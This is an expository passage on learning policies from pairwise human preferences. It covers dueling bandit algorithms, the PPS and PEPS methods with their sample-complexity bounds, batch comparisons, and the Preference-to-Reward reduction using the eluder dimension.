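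Beat-the-Mean also has a PAC version, which needs on the order of γ⁶K log(KN/δ)/ε² comparisons. Here N is the number of recorded comparisons per action at which the algorithm stops. The printed version takes ε as an input, but only uses it to calculate N. A learner could instead fix N and work out the accuracy it will get, which is

ε = 6γ³ √(ln(K³N/δ)/N).

This is why Xu and colleagues classify Beat-the-Mean as an algorithm that can start without knowing ε. It does have to know γ.

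### Tournaments with a target accuracy

The bound for Beat-the-Mean still has K inside the logarithm. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) removes this K with an algorithm called KNOCKOUT, which assumes strong stochastic transitivity (or the γ version) and the triangle inequality. KNOCKOUT pairs the actions at random, compares each pair many times, and sends the winners to the next round.

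In round i, KNOCKOUT allows a loss of cε/2^(i/3), where c = 2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26, and a failure probability of δ/2^i. Over all rounds, the allowed losses add up to at most ε and the failure probabilities to at most δ. By the triangle inequality, the best action's margin over the final winner is at most the sum of the losses.

In each round of KNOCKOUT, only the match involving the best remaining action can do any harm. If that action loses to one that is nearly as good, transitivity ensures that the best survivor is also nearly as good. KNOCKOUT therefore avoids the log K factor that usually comes from guarding against K separate failures at once.

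The later rounds are stricter, but they have fewer matches. From one round to the next, the number of matches halves and each match becomes about 1.6 times as long, ignoring a slowly growing logarithm. Each round thus costs about 0.8 times as much as the one before, and the total is of order

K log(1/δ)/ε².

Falahatgar and colleagues infer from earlier work by Feige and colleagues (1994) that every algorithm needs at least this many comparisons in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Any of the K actions might be the best by slightly more than ε, and checking each one takes about 1/ε² comparisons.

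*Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017), a second paper from the same group, does not assume the triangle inequality. It starts with a simple procedure called SEQ-ELIMINATE, which keeps one action as champion and compares it with challengers one at a time. A challenger replaces the champion only if a test concludes that the challenger is better by at least ε. If the challenger is better by less than ε, either result is acceptable.

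Errors don't build up here if every test gives an acceptable result. The champion never gets worse, and any champion that eliminates the best action must be within ε of that action. By strong stochastic transitivity, every later champion is then within ε too. But all K − 1 tests have to be reliable at once, which brings back a factor of log K.

Their full algorithm, OPT-Maximize, removes this factor by reducing the number of actions before it runs SEQ-ELIMINATE. It finds a fairly good action from a random sample, discards the actions that aren't clearly better than it, and runs SEQ-ELIMINATE on the few that remain if the sampled action might not be good enough. According to Xu and colleagues, OPT-Maximize needs on the order of K log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons. This is the same optimal rate as KNOCKOUT's, but OPT-Maximize needs a weaker assumption, so its guarantee, unlike KNOCKOUT's, covers X, Y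 and Z from the previous section at temperature 0.1.

These rates are a poor guide to small problems. On the four actions above, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, SEQ-ELIMINATE runs three tests of 1,016 comparisons each, for a total of 3,048. KNOCKOUT may use up to about 19,760. Its upper limit stays above SEQ-ELIMINATE's until K exceeds 10⁴¹, even though its formula has no log K. The shrinking step in OPT-Maximize removes no actions unless there are more than about 110.

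But KNOCKOUT usually uses far fewer comparisons than its limit because it ends a match once the winner is clear. If the first round pairs A with D and B with C, and observed win rates again equal the true ones, those matches take 98 and 616 comparisons. The final between A and B takes 697, for a total of 1,411.

The table below lists what each algorithm assumes and what it must know before it starts, apart from δ.

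| Algorithm | Assumptions on margins | Must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Strong transitivity, triangle inequality | T |
| Beat-the-Mean | γ version of transitivity and triangle inequality, for triples with the best action | γ, and T, ε or N |
| KNOCKOUT | Strong transitivity or its γ version, triangle inequality | ε, and γ if above 1 |
| OPT-Maximize | Strong transitivity | ε |

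A dueling bandit algorithm that needs ε in advance is awkward to use inside a many-step algorithm, where the number of comparisons available may be unknown. One remedy is to start with a large ε and restart with half the value after each run. Each run takes about four times as many comparisons as the one before, so all the earlier runs together add only about a third to the number used in the last.

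### Without strong transitivity

*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* cites earlier proofs that finding the best of K actions takes on the order of K² comparisons if the win rates can be anything. The question is how much structure the win rates need for on the order of K comparisons to be enough.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines two standard conditions weaker than strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a beats b and b beats c. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that a doesn't lose to c on average. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires a's margin over c to be larger than the smaller of the other two margins, unless all three are equal. In *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*, Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018) prove that order K² comparisons are still needed under the weak condition, while a number linear in K is enough under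 a moderate condition, which they call medium.

Weak stochastic transitivity doesn't help much. Suppose the actions are ranked so that each one beats the action just below it heavily and all lower actions by a tiny margin. This satisfies the weak condition. To reject an action, the learner has to find the only one that clearly beats it, which takes about K/2 tries on average. That action is just one place higher in the ranking, so reaching the top takes on the order of K² comparisons. Strong stochastic transitivity rules out this case, because the top action would have to beat every other action at least as heavily as it beats the second.

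Finding the best action is also easier than learning everything about the actions. *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* shows that, assuming only strong stochastic transitivity, finding the best of K actions takes on the order of K comparisons, while ranking them all can take on the order of K². *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, under moderate transitivity, no method can meaningfully estimate the full table of win rates in the paper's setting.

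*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys several regret algorithms that assume only that a Condorcet winner exists. RUCB picks an action that could still plausibly beat all the others and compares it with the opponent that has the best plausible chance against it. Its regret is of order K² + K log T, and it doesn't need T in advance. MergeRUCB avoids the K² term by working in small batches, provided at most a third of the actions are uninformative ones that lose to all the others. RMED's regret matches the lower bound for large T, including the constant.

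These bounds are consistent with the K² result for weak transitivity because they leave out constants that depend on the margins. Those constants are enormous on the ladder, where the top action beats most others by almost nothing. If the Condorcet winner beat every other action by at least ε, a tournament with reliable matches would find it in a number of comparisons close to linear in K, whatever the margins among the other actions.

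When there may be no Condorcet winner, the learner can look for the action with the highest Borda score, which is its average win rate against a random opponent. *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* shows that finding an action within ε of the highest score takes on the order of K log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons, with no assumption about the win rates. However, the action with the highest Borda score may not be the Condorcet winner, even when one exists. For example, if A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B always beats C, A is the Condorcet winner but B has the highest Borda score.

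## Building a policy one state at a time

A dueling bandit algorithm could in principle handle a problem with many steps by treating every policy as one action. On the four-by-four grid, it would have 512 actions. A ten-by-ten grid has 81 cells with a choice between right and down, which gives 2⁸¹ policies, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Even an algorithm whose comparisons grow linearly with the number of actions would need too many to be practical at that size.

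Xu and colleagues instead run a small dueling bandit in each state, choosing only among the A moves available there. The ten-by-ten grid becomes 81 problems with two options each. But a move from the middle of the grid has no fixed quality, because its quality depends on what the walker does next, which the learner also has to work out.

### Why value iteration and Q-learning need more than comparisons

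When rewards are visible, value iteration handles this dependence by working backwards from the last step. It calculates each action's value as its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. Q-learning estimates the same values from experience. After each move, it shifts its estimate for that move towards the reward just received plus its current estimate for the best move in the next state. Both methods need numerical rewards, which comparisons don't provide because they only rank the options.

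A ranking of the states isn't enough when the outcomes of moves are random. As the earlier gamble between the best and worst states showed, the learner needs to know how far apart states are in value to average over the ones a move may lead to.

The unknown spacing between values is a bigger obstacle than the constant Xu and colleagues point to, which comparisons can't reveal. That constant raises the value of every action at a given step by the same amount, so value iteration would find the same policy whatever constant the learner assumed. To recover the spacing from answers, the learner would have to know the link function.

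Their algorithms don't use the link function or calculate the average. They make the move, the environment determines where the walker ends up, and they count how often the resulting trajectory wins. This works only if win rates agree with values. Assumption 1 guarantees that they do, because it requires the better policy's winning margin to be at least C₀ times its lead in value.

### Working backwards with a simulator

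The simpler of the two algorithms, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), needs a simulator that can place the walker in any state and draw what happens next. PPS goes through the steps of the episode in reverse order:

1. Take each state at the current step in turn and start a dueling bandit there, with the A moves as its actions.
2. When the bandit asks to compare moves a and a′, place the walker in the state twice. Play a the first time and a′ the second time, and let the walker finish both episodes with the policy already found for the later steps.
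3. Show the person the two trajectories and pass the answer to the bandit.
4. When the bandit settles on a move, make it the policy's choice in that state. Once every state at this step has a move, go back one step.

Suppose the grid's three rewards are in the second and third cells of the second row and in the bottom left corner. When PPS reaches the second cell of the second row, it learns to go right, because moving right collects another reward and moving down collects nothing more. It then goes back to the first cell of that row, which comes one step earlier in the episode. Moving right from there now collects both rewards in the row, for a total of 2/3, while moving down collects only the reward in the corner, worth 1/3. The person comparing the two therefore tends to prefer right.

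If PPS had compared these two moves before learning how to continue, the result could have been different. A walker that went right and then turned down would have collected only 1/3, the same as the walker that went to the corner. Working backwards ensures that PPS judges each move by the reward it can lead to when followed by good moves.

The order also ensures that each pair of actions has a fixed win rate, as the bandit algorithms of the previous section assume, because the learner has already chosen all the later moves. If it were still changing them, the win rates would change during the comparisons.

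With OPT-Maximize as the bandit, finding a move that no other beats by more than a margin ε₁ takes about A log(1/δ)/ε₁² comparisons. PPS sets ε₁ = C₀ε/H, so by Assumption 1 the chosen move is within ε/H of the best one in value. It also allows each state a failure probability of only δ/S. Over all S states, the number of comparisons is of order

H²SA log(S/δ)/ε².

Every comparison needs two trajectories of at most H steps, so the number of simulator steps is of order H³SA log(S/δ)/ε². Xu and colleagues treat C₀ as a constant and omit it from these formulas. It would appear as 1/C₀², which is about 20 on the grid with logistic answers at temperature 1. PPS also requires C₀, or a lower bound on it, to set ε₁.

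### Why the errors add up to at most ε

PPS picks a move that is good given its own later choices, which may themselves be slightly wrong. Xu and colleagues use the performance difference lemma, a standard identity, to show that these errors stay small even as they build on each other over H steps.

Let π* be an optimal policy and π̂ the policy that PPS found. A mixed policy follows π* for the first few steps and π̂ for the rest. With no steps of π*, the mixture is π̂, and with H steps it is π*. If H is 3, the mixtures with 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps of π* might have values 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.66. The total loss of 0.06 from using π̂ instead of π* is the sum of the differences between successive mixtures, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01.

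Two neighbouring mixtures differ at only one step. Both arrive there by following π*, so they are equally likely to be in any given state. One then plays the move that π* recommends and the other plays the move that π̂ recommends, and both continue with π̂. In symbols, the lemma is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = Σₕ E[ v(s; π*ₕ, then π̂) − v(s; π̂) ],

where s is the state that π* visits at step h and v(s; ·) is the expected reward from s onwards.

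Each term compares two moves from the same state with the same continuation. The bandit in that state compared moves in the same way, so its choice is at most ε/H worse than any other move, including the one π* would make. There are H terms, so the total loss is at most ε. The errors add rather than multiply because the lemma measures each move by how well π̂ would continue after it, not by how well an optimal policy would.

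The expectation is over the states that π* visits, and the learner doesn't know π*, so PPS solves every state to the same accuracy. PPS builds on work by Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues. Their paper, *Policy search by dynamic programming*, starts from a "baseline distribution" that indicates roughly how often a good policy visits each state. With a simulator, PPS doesn't need this information because it can visit every state.

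### Reaching a state without a simulator

Without a simulator, the learner has to start each episode at the beginning and take actions to reach the state it wants to study. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) works backwards like PPS, but it must also learn how to reach each state.

For each target state, PEPS defines a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else. A policy's value under this reward is its probability of reaching the target. Because PEPS defines the reward, it can compute it directly, so the standard methods that fail on comparisons work here. PEPS uses EULER, an algorithm for observable rewards. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) introduced EULER.

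EULER keeps a running estimate of the transition probabilities and runs a form of value iteration on it before each episode. It adds a bonus to moves it has rarely tried, then plays the policy that looks best with the bonuses included. The bonus is smaller when the value of the next state varies less, so EULER explores less where the outcome of a move hardly matters.

PEPS runs EULER for up to N₀ episodes per target. When EULER reaches the target, PEPS takes over, plays the move a that the bandit has selected, and finishes the episode with the policy already found. It does the same with a′ on the next arrival, and the person then compares the two continuations. EULER may reach the target by different routes, but in a Markov decision process the route doesn't affect what happens afterwards.

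Some states are so hard to reach that no reasonable number of episodes would produce enough visits. Let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can reach state s. PEPS's guarantee excludes states with μ(s) below ε/(2S). Values are at most 1 on Xu and colleagues' scale, and there are at most S such states, so wrong moves in all of them together lower the policy's value by at most ε/2. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, make the same division and call the remaining states "significant".

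For a significant state, EULER's regret bound determines how many episodes are enough. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the number of arrivals in N₀ episodes falls short of the ideal μ(s)N₀ by at most

√(μ(s)SAHN₀) + S²AH².

If μ(s)N₀ is a large enough multiple of S²AH², this shortfall is less than half of μ(s)N₀, so the walker reaches the target at least half as often as it could. The hardest significant state has μ(s) = ε/(2S), so N₀ must be of order S³AH²/ε. With S targets and H steps per episode, learning to navigate therefore takes about S⁴AH³/ε steps.

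Without the factor μ(s) under the square root, a hard-to-reach state would need N₀ of order SAH/μ(s)², and the number of navigation steps would grow like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Xu and colleagues attribute this factor to Theorem 1 of Zanette and Brunskill, but the quantity in that theorem is the largest variance that any single move can cause, which can be large even for a state that the walker rarely reaches. For example, if one cell leads to the target with probability 1/2, the variance there is 1/4 however rarely the walker reaches that cell. The proof still works, because Jin and colleagues give a version of EULER's bound that contains the probability of reaching the target.

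Jin and colleagues use the invented reward to build a dataset that is good enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function supplied later. They first learn to reach every significant state, then collect the data. A preference-based learner never receives a reward function, so it can't find a policy from such a dataset without further work. PEPS collects human comparisons while it explores and doesn't need to store exploration policies.

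### Two ways to spend the arrivals

Xu and colleagues prove one guarantee for a version of PEPS that stops at a preset accuracy and another for a version that uses every arrival. The table compares both guarantees with PPS, leaving out logarithms.

| Method | Bandit | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPS, with a simulator | OPT-Maximize | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| PEPS with a preset accuracy (Corollary 6) | OPT-Maximize | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε |
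| PEPS using every arrival (Corollary 8) | Beat-the-Mean | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε |

In the version with a preset accuracy, the bandit at each state stops once it has found a move within about ε/H of the best, as in PPS, so the number of comparisons is the same as with a simulator. The number of steps is much larger because a state that the walker reaches with probability ε/(2S) needs as many arrivals as one it always reaches. Each bandit needs about H²A/ε² arrivals, and dividing this by ε/(2S) gives N₀ of order SH²A/ε³. This N₀ is a worst case because PEPS stops early at states that are easy to reach.

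The other version sets no target accuracy and gives every state the same N₀ episodes. Suppose the walker can always reach one state but can reach another only 1% of the time. The second state gets about 1% as many comparisons, so the learner's error there is about ten times as large. But a wrong move there affects at most 1% of episodes, so the state contributes only a tenth as much to the total loss. Requiring equal accuracy in both states would waste steps on the one that matters less.

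In general, this version reaches an accuracy of about ε/√(μ(s)SH) at state s. The number of comparisons needed for that accuracy and the number of arrivals at s are both proportional to μ(s), so μ(s) cancels and about HSA/ε² episodes are enough for every significant state. Xu and colleagues then weight the error at each state by the probability that π* visits it, which is at most μ(s), and use Hölder's inequality to bound the sum by ε/2. Adding the ε/2 for the ignored states gives a total loss of at most ε.

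The drawback is extra questions about states that are easy to reach. At a state that the walker always reaches, the accuracy is ε/√(SH), which is finer than ε/H when S is larger than H. The leading term for steps is smaller than in the preset version by a factor of H/ε, but the number of comparisons is larger by a factor of S/H. The preset version is the better choice if steps are easy to collect and people's time is scarce.

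This trade-off appears only at very high accuracy, because both versions also need steps for navigation. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) uses the same kind of invented reward in problems with visible rewards and describes the steps needed to learn to explore as a lower-order term. That is true as ε shrinks, since the navigation term grows only like 1/ε. In Corollary 8, however, the navigation term exceeds the leading term whenever ε is above 1/(S²H), about 0.00065 on the grid. At ε = 0.1, it reduces the second version's advantage in steps on the grid from a factor of 60 to about 1.4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

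The comparison count printed in Corollary 8 also omits a term of order S⁴AH²/ε. The proof allows up to one comparison per episode, or SN₀ in all, and N₀ includes the episodes used for navigation, which add this term. A small change to the algorithm would make the printed count correct. If the learner stops asking about a state after roughly HSA/ε² comparisons, it already has the accuracy that the proof requires there, and the total is again of order HS²A/ε².

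A bandit that uses every arrival has to work without a preset accuracy, so Corollary 8 uses Beat-the-Mean. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues describe a two-phase version, PEPS2, that removes this restriction. It first learns to reach each state without asking any questions and estimates μ(s) by repeated walks. It then gives the bandit a target accuracy suited to each state, so it can use OPT-Maximize again. The printed step count omits the walks for estimating μ(s). The theorem uses about S²/ε² of these walks per state, but about S/ε would be enough, because the estimate only has to be right to within a constant factor.

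### The simulations

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on the four-by-four grid and on a randomly generated problem with 20 states, four at each of five steps. In the random problem, most moves lead with high probability to one or two of the four states at the next step. The rewards are random too, scaled so that the lowest is 0 and the average is 1.

One of the two baselines was Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), an algorithm by Novoseller and colleagues. It keeps probability distributions over the transitions and the hidden rewards, draws two complete guesses from them, and compares the best policy under each. The other was EPMC, an older method that estimates the value of each move from preferences instead of rewards.

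The experiments used a logistic formula to generate all the answers, with the temperature c set to either 0.001, where mistakes are very rare, or 1. Each method could use between two and eight episodes per non-terminal state, and each experiment ran 32 times. On the grid at c = 0.001, PEPS almost always found an optimal policy. At c = 1, the results of all three methods varied widely from run to run. On the random problem, PEPS beat both baselines by more than two standard deviations, and EPMC hardly improved as the budget grew.

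The budgets help explain the difference between the two temperatures. Eight episodes per state give four comparisons per state on average. When answers are almost always correct, a single comparison is enough to choose between two moves. On the grid at c = 1, a person picks the better of two routes only 58% of the time when the routes differ by one reward. Four such answers, with ties broken by a coin flip, lead to the right move about 62% of the time, so no method could do well with so little data. The random problem has larger rewards, which makes answers at the same temperature more reliable.

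In further tests, PEPS did better than the baselines on both problems when the answers were noiseless. With a linear link of slope 0.01, which makes the answers almost random, it did about as well as the baselines on the grid and better on the random problem. Xu and colleagues also varied the horizon H and found that the error grew roughly in proportion to it. The leading term of Corollary 8 predicts this, because H²/ε² stays the same if ε grows in proportion to H.

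These experiments use a different version of PEPS from the one in the theorems. It divides a fixed number of episodes evenly among the states and requests comparisons at whichever state the walker reaches at the current step, even if that isn't the target. It also replaces EULER with Q-learning, which is faster to compute and works here because the learner observes the invented reward. The results support the general approach but don't test the bounds.

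The comparison with the baselines wasn't entirely even either. Xu and colleagues searched among 108 combinations of settings for PEPS but ran DPS and EPMC mostly at their defaults. Both baselines were also designed to keep regret low during learning, whereas the experiments measured only how good the final policy was. Xu and colleagues suggest that PEPS did better because the baselines need good value estimates before they can explore well, and so explored almost at random. This is plausible, but they didn't run an experiment to separate this effect from that of tuning.

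No human answered any of the questions. A NeurIPS referee who reviewed the paper by Xu and colleagues asked for tests with real people and on larger problems if the algorithm was meant to be the main contribution.

### What the guarantees depend on

Both algorithms require the person to compare partial trajectories that start in the same state. In PEPS, the two walkers may have collected different rewards on the way to this target state. If the person watched the whole episodes, a walker that picked up an extra reward of 1/3 before the target could win even if its next move was worse. So the learner must show only what happened from the target onwards, and the person must judge that part by itself. This is easy on a grid but harder in a task such as a conversation, where the end makes little sense without the beginning.

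The counts also assume that each step has its own set of states, as on the grid, where the walker can be in a given cell at only one step. If the same S states can occur at every step, S in the formulas becomes SH, as a referee of the paper pointed out. The comparison count is then H³SA/ε² in Corollary 6 and H³S²A/ε² in Corollary 8.

Each bandit also requires its own conditions on margins, listed in the previous section. These must now hold in every state, for the policies that begin with each possible move and continue with π̂. The conditions concern triples, so they hold automatically on the grid, which has only two moves. With three or more moves, logistic answers can violate the triangle inequality, as policies X, Y and Z showed earlier. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) lists this dependence on the bandit as one of PEPS's main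 limitations, along with higher sample counts than necessary.

Assumption 1 matters more than any of these, because if it fails, PEPS can choose the wrong move and further answers can reinforce the error. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, give an example much like the earlier one in which a policy with a rare large reward lost most of its comparisons. In the version they simulated, one move gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and just under 1 otherwise, so it is worth almost 1.9 on average. The other move always gives exactly 1. If the person makes no mistakes, PEPS would choose the second move and lose nearly half of the achievable value, and further answers would only strengthen the evidence for that choice.

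Zhang and colleagues fix this by showing the person two batches of trajectories and asking which batch is better on average. In the example, the first move wins if its batch contains at least one reward of 10. This happens 34% of the time with four trajectories per batch and 52% with seven, so seven are enough for the better move to win more often than not. In general, they prove that a batch size of order D²/Δ² is enough, where D is the largest possible total reward and Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best move and any other.

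BSAD, an algorithm built on this idea, also works backwards with a dueling bandit in each state. It explores all the states at a step together, and moves back a step as soon as the best move in each of them is clear. Its bound on the number of episodes grows in proportion to S, but it also grows like A³ and is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest winning margin. BSAD looks for the exact best policy, so it can take a very long time to choose between two nearly equal moves, whereas PEPS with a preset accuracy would accept either. The analysis also assumes that the walker can reach every state with positive probability, and the bound grows as the lowest of these probabilities shrinks.

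In simulations on a small variant of their example, BSAD settled on a worse policy with batches of two and four but found the best one with larger batches. It also learned faster than a batched version of PEPS with a fixed exploration length. The simulated person judged batch averages without mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing batches shouldn't be much harder for people than comparing single trajectories, as long as the batches aren't too large. They give no data on this, and the claim seems doubtful when someone has to watch 14 trajectories and average them mentally before giving one answer.

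Referees of the original paper also questioned Assumption 1. One considered it very strong and thought behavioural economics had already shown that real people don't satisfy it. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper but objected to treating a comparison of two trajectories as a vote between the policies that produced them. In the meta-reviewer's view, people are asked about trajectories so that the learner can find out about the reward function, and what it learns about rewards determines what it can conclude about values.

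## Turning comparisons into rewards for a standard algorithm

If the learner knows the link function, it can estimate the hidden rewards from people's answers and pass them to an algorithm built for visible rewards, as that meta-reviewer had in mind. Theorists call this a reduction because it turns a new problem into one they already know how to solve.

### When a single answer can serve as a reward

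Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, did this for problems with one decision. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and a linear link of slope 1/2, so action y beats action x with probability

(1 + reward of y − reward of x)/2.

Suppose three actions are worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the learner compares each one against the worst. The three actions then win 80%, 75% and 50% of the time. Against the best action, they would win 50%, 45% and 20%. Changing the opponent shifts all the win rates by the same amount, and the gaps between them stay at half the gaps in reward. So an ordinary bandit algorithm can count each win as a reward of 1 and each loss as 0. It needs only one answer per question, because it already averages over many rounds.

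Regret counts both actions, however, so the learner can't keep using a bad opponent. Ailon and colleagues give three ways to improve it:

- Doubler works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. It draws opponents at random from the actions that the bandit algorithm chose in the previous phase. If the bandit algorithm's regret is logarithmic in T, this adds a factor of log T.
- MultiSBM runs a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each possible opponent, and the action that a copy chooses becomes the next opponent. The best action soon becomes the opponent in most rounds, so one copy does most of the work. For large T, the regret is of the same order as with visible rewards.
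- Sparring lets two bandit algorithms choose one action each, and gives 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser.

Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 simulated settings, but Ailon and colleagues couldn't prove a bound for it, because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) shows that standard bandit algorithms can have almost linear regret when the baseline shifts in this way, and proves a bound for Sparring with two copies of an algorithm that can handle such shifts. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) extends the reduction to dueling bandits that have a Condorcet winner but no hidden rewards.

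Using raw answers as rewards depends on the linear link. With a logistic link, changing the opponent also changes the gaps between win rates, and when outcomes are random, the better action may lose most of its comparisons. The learner therefore has to convert win rates back into rewards before it averages over outcomes. It can't do this with a single answer, which gives a win rate of 0% or 100%, because no finite difference in reward produces either rate under a logistic link.

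### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Wang and colleagues solve this by asking people the same question many times. Their Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) supplies a reward whenever a reinforcement learning algorithm requests one, and collects new human comparisons only if it can't infer the reward from earlier answers. In the tabular version, each request concerns a single state-action pair, such as moving right from a particular cell. People compare the immediate rewards of two such pairs.

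P2R works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all reward functions that the designers consider possible. Pick one state-action pair as a fixed reference.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a pair, look in memory. If the pair has a stored reward, return it.
3. Otherwise, calculate the pair's reward minus the reference's under every function still in the set. If all the results lie within 2ε₀ of each other, return any one of them and store it.
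4. If they are further apart, have people compare the pair with the reference m times, and record the share of wins.
5. Find the reward difference x for which σ(x) is closest to that share. Return x and store it.
6. Remove every reward function that fits the estimates badly. For each function, add up the squared errors over all pairs that people have compared so far, and remove the function if the sum exceeds ε₀²/4.

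The reference has to be something that actually happened in the environment. Wang and colleagues require this of everything people compare, because people may find it hard to judge artificial examples such as random pixels. Measuring rewards relative to the reference only shifts them all by a constant, which is harmless here. The memory in step 2 ensures that the algorithm always receives the same reward for the same pair, since step 3 could otherwise return a different number on each visit.

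For example, take the four-by-four grid with a logistic link at temperature 1 and ε₀ = 0.1. Suppose the designers know that a move's reward depends only on the cell it enters. The reference is a move into an empty cell. Two other moves, one right and one down, enter a cell with a reward of 1/3.

The algorithm first requests the reward for the move to the right. The possible differences between this reward and the reference's range from −1 to 1, so P2R needs human comparisons. If people prefer this move to the reference in 58.26% of comparisons, P2R returns ln(0.5826/0.4174), or 0.333. It keeps only the reward functions for which the difference is between 0.283 and 0.383.

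Next, the algorithm requests the reward for the move down. No comparison has included this move, but it enters the same cell, so every remaining function gives it a reward in the same range. That range is 0.1 wide, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so P2R can return a value such as 0.30 without requesting a comparison. When the algorithm later moves right into the cell again, P2R returns the stored value, 0.333.

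Step 3 saves questions here only because the designers knew the two moves were related. In a plain table, where each pair can have any reward, P2R would have to query both moves. The only reward it could infer without a query would be the reference's own, which is 0 by definition.

### Why P2R runs out of questions

The number of pairs that people have to compare for P2R depends on how much one reward reveals about another. Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced a measure of this, the eluder dimension, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They describe a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but has to tell them something new each time. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of statements she can make before they know her position.

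To define it, take a class of functions and an accuracy ε. An input x is ε-dependent on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and g in the class that satisfy

√[(f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))²] ≤ ε

also differ by at most ε at x. Otherwise, x is ε-independent of them. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it.

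In a table, this length is at most SA. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) points out that every input is dependent on itself. A state-action pair therefore can't appear twice in the sequence. If the rewards are unrelated, the sequence can include every pair, because two tables may agree on all the earlier pairs and still differ on the next. The grid has 24 moves but only 15 cells to enter, so knowing that rewards depend only on the cell entered lowers the limit from 24 to 15.

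Russo and Van Roy also explain why the VC dimension, a standard measure from statistics, doesn't work here. Suppose one of n actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Predicting the reward of a random action is easy, because 0 is almost always right, and the VC dimension is 1. But a learner looking for the rewarding action may have to try nearly all of them, and the eluder dimension is n.

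The eluder dimension, d, limits the number of pairs that P2R asks about. When P2R has to ask about a pair, two of the remaining reward functions differ by at least 2ε₀ on it, so at least one of them is wrong by ε₀ or more. That function passed step 6, so it is close to the estimates for all the earlier pairs. If those estimates are accurate, the function nearly matches the true reward on the earlier pairs but differs from it on the new one, which makes the new pair independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most d times.

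The proof requires each estimate to be within ε₀/(4√d) of the true value, because step 6 adds up the squares of as many as d errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes m repetitions, where m is of order d log(d/δ)/(α²ε₀²) and α is the slope constant.

### What the theorem guarantees

P2R returns slightly inaccurate rewards, so the algorithm that uses them has to tolerate small errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy in the same number of episodes when every reward is off by up to g(ε).

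Their Theorem 4 assumes that the true reward function is in the starting set and that the learner knows the link function, whose slope is at least α. Suppose a g(ε)-robust algorithm needs C episodes when rewards are visible. With P2R, it finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using C episodes and, up to logarithms, about

d²/(α²g(ε)²)

comparisons. One factor of d comes from the number of pairs that P2R asks about and the other from the repetitions for each pair. P2R sets ε₀ to g(ε)/2, which keeps the errors in its rewards below g(ε).

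Every tabular algorithm still works if each reward is off by at most ε/(4H). Over H steps, such errors change the value of any policy by at most ε/4. If the algorithm finds a policy within ε/2 of the best under the inaccurate rewards, that policy is within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε of the best under the true ones. Aiming for ε/2 instead of ε takes about four times as many episodes, a constant factor left out of the rates.

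Wang and colleagues also show how to make any other algorithm robust, by replacing each reward with a large random reward with the same average. This only guarantees that the algorithm tolerates errors of about 1/C. With g(ε) = 1/C, the number of comparisons in Theorem 4 grows with the square of the number of episodes.

Proposition 5 applies the theorem to UCBVI-BF, a standard tabular algorithm. With P2R, it finds an ε-optimal policy using, up to logarithms,

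H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons.

The number of episodes matches the benchmark for visible rewards.

This result applies to comparisons of the immediate rewards of single state-action pairs, not of whole trajectories. On the grid, people only have to say which of two cells holds the larger reward. They don't have to consider the rest of the route, as they would in the action comparisons that Xu and colleagues describe, and the learner doesn't have to solve a credit assignment problem. But many tasks have no immediate reward that a person could judge. A chess move in the middle of a game earns nothing by itself, and someone who judges it by where it leads isn't comparing immediate rewards.

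P2R can also work with whole trajectories, but the learning algorithm then receives only one reward per episode. UCBVI-BF needs one per step, so Wang and colleagues use a different algorithm. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that in non-tabular problems, learning from one reward per episode can be exponentially harder than from one per step.

### Whether preferences cost little extra

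Wang and colleagues claim that learning from preferences has "small or no extra costs" compared with learning from rewards. Proposition 5 supports this for the number of episodes. They also say that the number of comparisons "does not scale with the sample complexity" of the learning algorithm. P2R does query at most d pairs, however often the algorithm visits them, but the number of repetitions per pair grows like 1/ε², just as the number of episodes does.

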